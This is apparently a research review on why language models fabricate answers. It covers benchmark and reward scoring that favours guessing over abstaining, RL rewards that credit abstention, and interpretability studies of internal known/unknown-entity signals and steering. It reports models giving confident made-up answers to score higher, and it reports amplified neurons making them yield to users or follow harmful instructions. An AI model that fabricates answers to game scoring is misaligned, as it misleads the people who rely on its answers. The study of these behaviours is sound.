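If models confabulate because questions differ from their post-training data, post-training on a wider range of tasks should help. Zhang and colleagues found that training on five datasets together improved the ranking of answers on a sixth. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that training a model to express confidence on one task didn't reliably help on another, while training on several tasks worked better. It didn't test abstention.

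## Rewards and test scores that favour guessing

When Kang and colleagues gave abstentions the same reward as wrong answers, their models learned to guess. Most tests of language models also score abstentions the same as wrong answers. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong (the Production Guild of Great Britain has those initials). On a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, each of these answers would score 0, the same as "I don't know".

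### The threshold rule

Let q be the probability that a model's best answer to a question is right. Under right-or-wrong scoring, answering earns q points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever q is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. The proof assumes that one of a finite number of plausible answers is right, so at least one of them must have some chance of earning the point. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

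A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and an abstention scores 0. Answering then earns on average

q × 1 − (1 − q) × L = q(1 + L) − L,

which is above zero only if

q > L/(1 + L).

So the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above this threshold:

| Penalty L | Threshold | Average score at q = 60% | At q = 80% | At q = 95% |
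|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that followed the rule perfectly would still give some false answers. With a penalty of 1, it should answer a question it has a 60% chance of answering correctly, and it will get about four in ten such questions wrong. The choice is much clearer for random birthdays, where a penalty of just 0.003 points makes guessing worse than abstaining.

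Test designers can get the same threshold without negative marks by scoring errors 0 and giving abstentions partial credit of L/(1 + L). For example, awarding 0.75 points for "I don't know" sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3.

### Training rewards and public tests

The claim that incentives cause fabrication combines two claims that need different evidence, one about training rewards and one about public benchmarks. In reinforcement learning, the reward directly changes the model's weights, so it can teach the model to guess. A benchmark doesn't change the model itself, and OpenAI acknowledges in a blog post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks act through developers, who choose data, architectures and training methods partly by their effect on scores. If two models are identical except that one abstains when unsure and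 the other always guesses, the one that guesses will get a higher accuracy score, and a developer who selects models by accuracy will keep it.

To see how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations from four leaderboards. Only WildBench, which grades replies to real users' requests, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 out of 10 because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors could get 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, also reports calibration, but a well-calibrated model can still fabricate.

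This survey shows that the incentive exists, but not how much it influences developers. OpenAI's own models suggest that it doesn't decide everything. Kalai and colleagues reran SimpleQA on o4-mini and the later GPT-5-mini, first with the plain questions and then with an added statement that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure:

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Fabrication rate |
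|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 25% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 99% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 98% |

o4-mini was more accurate on the plain questions, but GPT-5-mini would have scored higher with any penalty above about 0.08 points per error. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy, so it can't be selecting only for accuracy on tests like this.

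The instruction to guess raised GPT-5-mini's fabrication rate from 25% to 98%. Distance from the training data can't explain the jump, because the model's weights and the factual questions were the same both times. With the instruction, the model answered about 62 more questions in every 100, and only about 6 of those extra answers were right, so it had been abstaining mostly on questions it was unlikely to get right.

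### An experiment with stated scoring

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether different scoring would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They used four leading models of early 2026 and all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In this method, a model answers each question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains.

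In one condition, the prompt contained only the question. In the other, it also stated how much credit an abstention would earn, which the researchers call an "open rubric". Each cell below gives the average score without the check, then with it:

| Model | Scoring unstated, no penalty | Scoring unstated, penalty 1 | Scoring stated, no penalty | Scoring stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
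| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no penalty, the score is the accuracy. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers, which the check reduced from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. The check also lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it even though it removed two-thirds of the errors.

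The penalty was enough to reverse that choice even when the prompt didn't mention it. In the second column, all four models scored higher with the check. Stating the rule mattered most when there was no penalty, where the check no longer lowered accuracy. This is partly because abstaining could never help in that condition, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead.

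Stating a penalty of 1 also raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 without any check, so the model adjusted its answers somewhat to the stated penalty. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

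The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting a useful method. It doesn't test whether such scores made these models fabricate, because the researchers trained no models and didn't study how any company chose between versions. The check would reduce errors in much the same way even if the habit of guessing came from pretraining or fine-tuning examples instead.

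### Reinforcement learning that reduces abstention

Training experiments provide more direct evidence. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The researchers measured how often models abstained on such questions, using a small language model as a judge that agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

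They tested Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of post-training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences. It then fell after the last stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program could check. The larger version showed a consistent pattern. Since each stage starts from the previous model, this is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated assistants, although the last stage changed the training material as well as the reward.

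In the best-known result from Kirichenko and colleagues, two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary assistants they were built from. This is weaker evidence about rewards, because both reasoning models learned by imitating another model's worked solutions. If nearly every solution ended in a definite answer, supervised training alone could have taught them to abstain less. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also attributes weaker abstention to reasoning fine-tuning, after testing seven reasoning models. These models' reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

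Extra reasoning didn't help much in *AbstentionBench* either. When one model could reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it solved more problems but abstained no more often, and on one dataset less often. The reasoning text often expressed doubt before the model gave a definite final answer.

Shi and colleagues tested the effect of the reward more directly. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if necessary. All the problems were solvable, and the models earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after.

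In one altered problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number, but the problem no longer states that the list started at 1. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Rewarding abstention on unanswerable problems, in a mixture where they made up 10%, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on the unanswerable word problems to 85%. The same mixture raised a smaller mathematics model's rate only from 0% to 4%. When half the problems were unanswerable, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on solvable mathematics fell from about 36% to 25%.

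This reward still favours guessing on questions that have an answer. If a problem is solvable but the model can't solve it, a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, so a guess can only help. The same would be true if the model were asked for a stranger's birthday and didn't know it.

### Rewards that give credit for abstaining

The reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error applies the threshold rule with a penalty of 1. Wei and colleagues found a contrast between this reward and one that treats abstentions as errors, which follows from their training method. The method samples a group of replies to each question, then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

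Suppose a group has six wrong answers and two abstentions. If abstentions count as errors, all eight replies score −1, so the model learns nothing from the group. If abstentions score 0, the average is −0.75, so training makes abstaining more likely and wrong answers less likely. Abstentions that score 0 are above the average whenever the group has more wrong answers than right ones, which matches the 50% threshold. When abstentions count as errors, they never score above the average, and they score below it whenever any reply is right. In the experiment, abstention quickly fell to almost zero when it was scored as an error.

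The results held for a second model and for questions with supporting documents. Averaged over four question sets, including the one used in training, they were:

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | Original assistant | 23% | 61% | 16% | 79% |
| | Abstention scored as an error | 29% | 71% | 1% | 99% |
| | Abstention scored 0 | 19% | 13% | 69% | 16% |
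| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | Original assistant | 38% | 54% | 8% | 87% |
| | Abstention scored as an error | 52% | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| | Abstention scored 0 | 44% | 19% | 37% | 34% |

When the model had documents to read, the reward that treated abstentions as errors slightly reduced wrong answers, because the model got more questions right. But it also almost eliminated abstention, so the model gave a wrong answer to nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly. Some of these wrong answers were probably misreadings of the documents rather than fabrications.

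A fixed reward treats all abstentions alike, even when the model could have answered correctly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, vary the reward using the other replies to the same question. They estimate the probability, s, that the model's accuracy on the question is below 50%, and reward each abstention with

0.5 × (2s − 1).

If a group contains three wrong answers and no right ones, the formula gives s = 0.94, and an abstention scores about +0.44. With three right answers and no wrong ones, an abstention scores −0.44. The method also penalises confident errors more heavily. A wrong answer scores −1.41 at 90% confidence but −1.05 at 30%, where confidence is the average probability the model gave to the answer's tokens.

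The researchers gave every model the same five Wikipedia passages for each question. Their averages over three question sets, converted here into the three outcomes, were:

| Model | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Right or wrong only | 53.8% | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| | Fixed +1, 0, −1 | 42.2% | 20.3% | 37.5% |
| | CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right or wrong only | 55.3% | 44.7% | 0.0% |
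| | Fixed +1, 0, −1 | 38.3% | 22.9% | 38.8% |
| | CalibraRL | 40.0% | 19.2% | 40.8% |

Both rewards that treat abstentions separately cut wrong answers by about half or more. CalibraRL's advantage over the fixed reward is less clear. Qwen gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones with CalibraRL than with the fixed reward. For Llama, both rates were about six points lower with CalibraRL, so the model mainly became more cautious, and its net score with a penalty of 1 stayed the same.

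Other methods also adjust the credit for abstaining. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) bases it on the model's confidence, as indicated by its sampled replies, and did better than a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets. For models that search the web, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) starts with a credit of 1 minus the estimated chance of success on the question, then adjusts it if the model abstains too often or too rarely overall. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the size of the credit directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. In *Abstain-R1*, accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply when needless abstentions carried no penalty.

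The way a training method processes a reward can also keep it from having its intended effect. In an earlier project, researchers put a confidence target p in each prompt and set the penalty for wrong answers to p/(1 − p), so that the model should answer only when its chance of being right was above p. The model did not adjust to the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to a training step that divides each group's scores by their standard deviation.

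Suppose half the replies in a group are right and half are wrong. With a target of 50%, right replies score +1 and wrong ones score −1. With a target of 90%, they score +1 and −9, so the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns these scores back into +1 and −1, which removes the larger penalty. The same happens in any group with only two different scores, and most groups had only one or two.

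He and colleagues removed the division and scaled the rewards so that the largest penalties didn't dominate training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and factual questions with varying targets, then tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%. So one model can learn to respond to different penalties. Its accuracy still fell about nine points short of the 90% target, which means it answered too many questions that it was unlikely to get right.

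### The objection that rewards cannot reveal missing knowledge

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, represent patterns in text and nothing about the world. Where the training text is thin, the model has only a weak signal for how to continue, and it can't distinguish a rare fact from a contradictory or missing one. It then fills the gap with plausible text. A reward may change how often the model outputs "I don't know", but on this view the model has no means of applying the phrase to the right questions, because the phrase is only another pattern of words.

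Their evidence comes from an external checker, the Licensing Oracle, which compares a model's claims with a database of facts and blocks any it can't confirm. In tests on US rivers and on philosophers, no false answers got through. This shows that a checker with the relevant facts can prevent fabrication. Their experiments don't vary a reward, so they can't show what rewards can do.

The experiment by Wei and colleagues is a better test. If a model had no information about which questions it could answer, abstaining more often would reduce its right and wrong answers by the same proportion. On the question sets not used in training, the reward of 0 for abstentions raised Llama 3.1 8B's abstention rate from 15% to 50%. If the extra abstentions had been random, its correct answers would have fallen from 29% to about 17%. They fell only to 28%, while wrong answers fell by more than half.

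So the model must have had some usable information about whether it could answer. That information may be purely statistical, as Ackermann and Emanuilov would say, but it was enough to remove most of the false answers with little loss. GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA also mostly replaced wrong answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally that a problem can't be solved but often answer it anyway, and changing the reward could plausibly help with that.

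The objection is right that rewarding abstention doesn't add missing facts, and that a model has imperfect information about its own knowledge. After training, the Llama model still gave a false answer to about one question in five. An external checker could block some of those errors, but only on subjects its database covers.

### Which questions draw fabricated answers

A scoring rule usually applies equally to every question, so knowing the rule isn't enough to predict which questions a model will answer with fabrications. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the best strategy is to answer every question. The model then makes errors where it can't produce the right answer, and predicting where requires information about its training data and what it learned from them.

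With a penalty for wrong answers, the threshold rule predicts whether the model will answer each question, but only if we know the model's chance of being right. A model that estimated this chance well would never invent a birthday at a penalty of 1. If a model does invent one, its estimate may be too high for that person, or training may not have taught it to act on the estimate. The rule doesn't explain why either would happen for one name and not another.

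Zhang and colleagues found both kinds of misjudgement in Llama 3 8B, before any extra training, on real search questions. Many of its wrong answers had an average token probability above 80%. It also sometimes abstained on questions that it almost always got right when it did answer. No single threshold on average token probability could separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

The same reward can also produce different results on different kinds of question. After CalibraRL training on TriviaQA, the Llama model's right answers outnumbered its wrong ones by 9.7 percentage points on the search questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones. To predict such differences, researchers would need to measure, before the model replies, how likely it is to be right and whether it will act on that information.

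## Internal signals that separate known from unknown

By the time a model starts its reply, it has computed activations for every token of the question, including the name of the person or thing the question is about. If these activations differ between names the model can recall facts about and names it can't, researchers could use the difference to predict when the model will fabricate an answer. They could also change the activations and test whether the model abstains more or less often.

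In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They found one internal direction that is active mostly on names the model knows and another that is active mostly on names it doesn't. When they strengthened the second direction, the model abstained on nearly every question about an unknown subject.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

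At each layer, a model represents a token as a list, x, of a few thousand numbers. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, because the model uses it for many purposes at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that breaks x down into parts that are easier to interpret.

Its first half, the encoder, multiplies x by a matrix and adds constants. This gives one number for each of many thousands of candidate features. The encoder then sets every number below a learned threshold to zero:

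a = JumpReLU(x·W_enc + b_enc)

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from the features that are still active. Each feature j has a fixed direction d_j, which is a list as long as x. The decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the features' activations:

x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b_dec

Training adjusts both halves to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. With only a few features available for each token, the autoencoder does best if each direction captures something that recurs in text. Researchers work out what a feature responds to after training, by reading the texts in which it is active, rather than specifying concepts in advance.

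A feature that is active on unknown names might still have no influence on the reply. To test this, researchers steer the model: as it runs, they add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations,

x_new = x + α·d_j,

and let the model continue. If the model abstains more often as α grows, its behaviour is sensitive to that direction. A large push in any direction can disrupt a model, so the test needs a comparison with random directions at the same strength.

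### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had Gemma complete statements about them. They classed a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels therefore depend on the model's recall, not on how popular a subject is, although a lucky guess can put a subject in the wrong group.

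They then recorded which features were active on the last token of each name. For detecting unknown names, a feature's score is

separation = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active.

A feature's score for detecting unknown names is the fraction of unknown names that activate it minus the fraction of known names that do. A feature active on 60% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.55. The score for detecting known names reverses the subtraction. In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off.

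To find features that work across subjects, the researchers scored each feature separately on players, films, cities and songs, then picked the one whose lowest score was highest. The known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". The unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", which was presented as a Beatles song.

As a further check, they used 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. They repeated the search in two larger models:

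| Share of new songs on which the feature was active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |

The features respond in the expected direction, but they often fail to activate. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the new songs activated neither feature. Some of the new songs that activated the known-entity feature may have done so because they share a title with an older song.

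### Steering Gemma towards abstention

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but Ferrando and colleagues steered the assistant version, which Google had fine-tuned to abstain on some questions. They asked it 100 questions about unknown subjects and added the unknown-entity direction at the end of the subject's name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. The model then abstained almost every time. As a control, they steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength.

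Adding the known-entity direction reduced abstentions only slightly, but it could still cause a fabrication. The model originally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but made up an answer when steered this way. The researchers also altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, and abstentions fell sharply.

The pushes were very large, about twice the length of the activations, and the results could be erratic. When asked where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model made up the answer Berlin. At steering strengths of 200 and 300, it replied that it had no access to such information. At 500, within the range used in the main experiment, it called him a professional soccer player.

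Effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity direction didn't reduce abstentions. The features are already present in the base models, so Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. That would help explain how a model can say "I don't know" about names that never appeared in its fine-tuning examples.

### The effect on attention to the name

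The unknown-entity direction also interferes with recall. An attention layer contains many heads, each of which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. When Gemma completes a statement about a known subject, heads in early layers gather the parts of the name at its last token. Heads in later layers then copy attributes from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model computes the next word. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these later heads promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", and another promotes "NBA" and "basketball".

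These later heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the unknown-entity direction at a known name reduced the heads' attention to that name, while adding the known-entity direction at an unknown name increased it. A model steered with the unknown-entity direction is therefore more likely to abstain and less able to retrieve what it knows. If it does answer, its answer will depend less on the name in the question. Dang and colleagues saw a similar loss of attention to names after training a model on unknown facts.

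The effect on attention varied between models. The researchers compared each direction with ten random features. The unknown-entity direction reduced attention significantly more than the random feature in nine of the ten comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and in all ten for Llama, but in only one for Gemma 2 9B. The second-best unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 9B did so in nine.

### A default of abstention in Claude 3.5 Haiku

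Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how signals like these interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a replacement model that imitates Haiku using 30 million features that are easier to interpret, to map which features contributed to a particular word in a reply. They then checked the map by strengthening or weakening groups of features in Haiku itself.

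One test name, Michael Batkin, was unfamiliar to Haiku. The model continued the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, the assistant replied with an apology that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

The map suggests that the model abstains by default. A group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology, and these features receive input from others that are active in any conversation between a person and the assistant. "Unknown name" features, which also seem to be active by default when a name appears, promote the apology too. Features related to sport promote the name of a sport, but for Batkin their effect is weaker than that of the features promoting the apology.

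Features specific to Jordan activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model names his sport. On this account, the model doesn't need to detect that Batkin is unknown, because it abstains by default unless something about the name overrides this.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this in both directions. When they strengthened the "known answer" and "known entity" features in the Batkin conversation, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the "known answer" features in the Jordan conversation, Haiku sometimes gave replies suggesting uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

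Activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan conversation, however, wasn't enough to make the model abstain. The interventions also had to be quite strong compared with the features' normal activity, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. The circuit has been well tested in a few conversations, but nobody has measured how often it determines whether Haiku fabricates.

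Haiku and Gemma also seem to differ in which signal has more influence. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity direction had a strong effect and the known-entity direction had a weak one. In Haiku, the "known answer" features could reverse the outcome, but the "unknown name" features could not. Either the two models learned different mechanisms, or the two methods identified different parts of a similar mechanism.

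### Directions and neurons linked to confabulation

Researchers can also look for a direction without an autoencoder. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) wrote questions about real and invented subjects in eight categories, including celebrities, proteins, airports and legal topics. They recorded Llama 3 8B's activations at layer 14, just before the first word of the reply. They compressed these with a method that keeps only a small share of the numbers, then took the difference between the averages for real and invented subjects.

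A classifier trained on the celebrity questions separated real from invented subjects with 91.5% to 99% accuracy in the other seven categories. One trained on the medical questions reached only 50% to 58%, where chance is 50%. So the model has a fairly general signal, but researchers can easily miss it if they train the classifier on the wrong examples. The signal also seems to depend on what the question asks. A classifier trained on questions that need no knowledge of the subject, such as what the last letter of "Marie Curie" is, performed close to chance on the original questions.

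Steering along the celebrity direction also changed replies in other categories. Without steering, Llama lists symptoms for the fictitious "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder". When steered against confabulation, it replied that there is no such disorder, and steering the opposite way made it invent different symptoms. Stronger steering against confabulation lowered the rate of invented answers, and answers about real subjects stayed mostly intact at moderate strengths. At extreme strengths, the model's denials began to extend to real subjects. Ardoin and colleagues caution that what looks like one direction may combine several, such as one for unfamiliar topics and one for creative writing.

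Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons, the basic units of a model's feedforward layers. In six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, they measured each neuron's share of its layer's output while the model was writing the key words of an answer:

contribution = length of the neuron's output / length of the layer's total output

They then trained a classifier to predict from these contributions whether the answer was false, with a penalty that left it using fewer than one in a thousand neurons. On trivia questions it was right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

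The classifier also worked on questions about invented subjects in five of the six models, with accuracy from 72% to 97%. In Llama 3.1 8B it was right only 43% of the time, below the 51% achieved with random neurons. Trivia errors and answers about invented subjects evidently don't always produce the same internal signal.

Gao and colleagues propose that these neurons promote compliance in general. When the researchers amplified the neurons, models more often accepted false premises (such as that cats have feathers), gave up right answers when a user objected, and followed harmful instructions, although the trend was not always smooth. The neurons also predicted errors in the base models, and instruction tuning had changed their weights little, which suggests that the signal originates in pretraining. However, the researchers found that turning the neurons up or down was not enough to control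 hallucination effectively.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models. The selected neurons again predicted errors, with an AUROC from 0.61 to 0.97 depending on the model and the questions. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected in one model were strongly correlated with others that the classifier had not selected, and resampling the training data changed the selection considerably. The classifier seems to select a few neurons from a large group that carry much the same information.

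Silencing the neurons reduced accuracy slightly, by 2.4 percentage points on trivia in one model and by 0.9 points on biomedical questions in the other. This drop is surprising if the neurons cause false answers. However, Cavus and colleagues scored abstentions as incorrect, so the drop could reflect more abstentions, more false answers or both.

None of these neuron studies directly compares fabrications with abstentions. Gao and colleagues excluded abstentions from their training examples, so their classifier learned to separate wrong answers from right ones. They also took their measurements while the model was already writing its answer, too late to predict whether it would abstain. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that is active before the reply and separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, but they too used only questions that the model answered.

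*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares declined questions with wrong answers. The feature that best separated the two is associated with hedging and was active on 82% of declined questions and 12% of wrong answers. Another feature, associated with formal words such as "hereby" and "respectfully", was active on 97% and 40%. Both features predict the outcome well, but they may reflect the wording of a polite refusal already under way rather than the lack of knowledge behind it.

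### Newer and larger models

In 2026, two researchers tested the idea in more recent models and got contrasting results. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka steered Gemma 4 12B on questions in Polish about athletes. The steering direction was the average of the activations for well-known athletes minus the average for obscure and invented ones.

Pushing against this familiarity direction raised abstentions on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing along it lowered abstentions on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model wrote fluent, made-up biographies instead. Pushes of the same size in random directions never produced an abstention and often turned the output into nonsense. A second direction, found in a later layer by comparing declined with answered questions, could reduce abstentions on unfamiliar athletes but had no effect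 on well-known ones.

By Brzezinka's formula, the push towards abstention was about 39% of the length of the activations and the push towards fabrication about 13%, both much smaller than the pushes Ferrando and colleagues used. But Brzezinka pushed at every token, including those of the reply, and tested the direction on the same 42 athletes per group used to define it.

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, searched for the same kind of feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger reasoning model. The best single feature separated known from unknown subjects with an AUROC of 0.81, and the signal again peaked in the middle layers. However, steering with that feature did not match the model's abstentions more closely to what it knew.

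Vicentino then switched off 200 features together, which had a much larger effect than switching off 200 random ones. On known subjects, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and right ones fell from 8% to zero. The remaining replies, which presumably include the abstentions, fell from 30% to 23%. The features clearly affected the model's behaviour, but switching them off increased confabulation and did not improve the model's judgement about when to answer.

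### Whether models use these signals themselves

An intervention can change a model's behaviour without revealing how the model normally works. If adding a vector twice as long as the activations makes the model abstain, it may work through routes that the model never uses on ordinary questions. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore tested Ferrando and colleagues' published features at naturally occurring values.

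They first confirmed the original result. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstentions from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown subjects. They then set the feature near the top of its natural range, at the name only. Abstentions rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Raising the feature at the same token to the level reached in the published steering, which was higher than any the model produced by itself, added 12 points.

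In a second test, they paired questions about known subjects with similar questions about unknown ones. Gemma 2 2B abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown subjects. If a single feature accounted for this gap, copying its value from an unknown subject into the matching question about a known one should raise abstentions by about 27.7 points. Copying in the opposite direction should remove the gap. They did the same with a broader direction, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names:

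| Signal | Model | Gap in abstention | Share of gap reproduced on known names | Share of gap removed on unknown names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 27.7 points | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 27.7 points | 5% | 20% |
| Average direction | Gemma 2 2B | 27.7 points | 27% | 61% |
| Average direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 44.8 points | 89% | 7% |

None of the four single-feature results differs reliably from zero, though a test with only 148 pairs of questions could have missed a modest effect. Changing the average directions had a much larger effect. In Llama, giving a known name the value of an unknown one raised abstentions by about 40 points, so a change of the size that occurs naturally in this signal is nearly enough to make the model abstain. Giving an unknown name the value of a known one lowered abstentions by only about 3 points, possibly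 because other parts of the model carry the same information and keep it abstaining.

Gemma showed the reverse pattern. Changing the average direction removed more than half of the gap on unknown names but reproduced only about a quarter of it on known ones. Its abstentions seem to depend on this signal together with others.

Che and Li found a similar limit for recall. Models answer more accurately about "Battlefield Play4Free" than about "BFP4F", a rarer name for the same game. Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying all the activations at the common name into the question with the rare name recovered 10.6 of those points, so the useful information was present in those activations. Copying only the known-entity feature recovered none.

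### Familiarity as a learned gate

Researchers have found internal signals that separate known from unknown names in models from Google, Meta, Anthropic and Alibaba. In most of these models, steering along the signals changes whether the model abstains. We wouldn't expect such signals, especially ones that can trigger an abstention, if models fabricated simply because they became unreliable on inputs far from their training data.

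An unfamiliar name also doesn't determine the reply by itself. Haiku invented a sport for Michael Batkin when it was continuing plain text but abstained when it was acting as the assistant. This suggests that the model acquires a gate in training, which lets an answer through if the model recognises the name and otherwise leads to whatever default post-training has set. Fine-tuning experiments by Kang and colleagues showed the same dependence on training in the model's outputs, since the fine-tuning examples determined whether the model responded to an unfamiliar question with a guess or with "I don't know".

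These features may merely track how predictable a name's tokens are, which would make them an internal version of perplexity. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on ordinary web text and found that the correlation between a feature's activation and the token's probability was at most 0.07 in all three models. That is weaker evidence against this explanation than it seems, because the features are rarely active. If a feature is active on 0.5% of tokens, and those tokens are one standard deviation less predictable than the rest, the correlation would still be only about −0.07. The researchers did find that tokens that activated the unknown-entity features tended to be somewhat less predictable.

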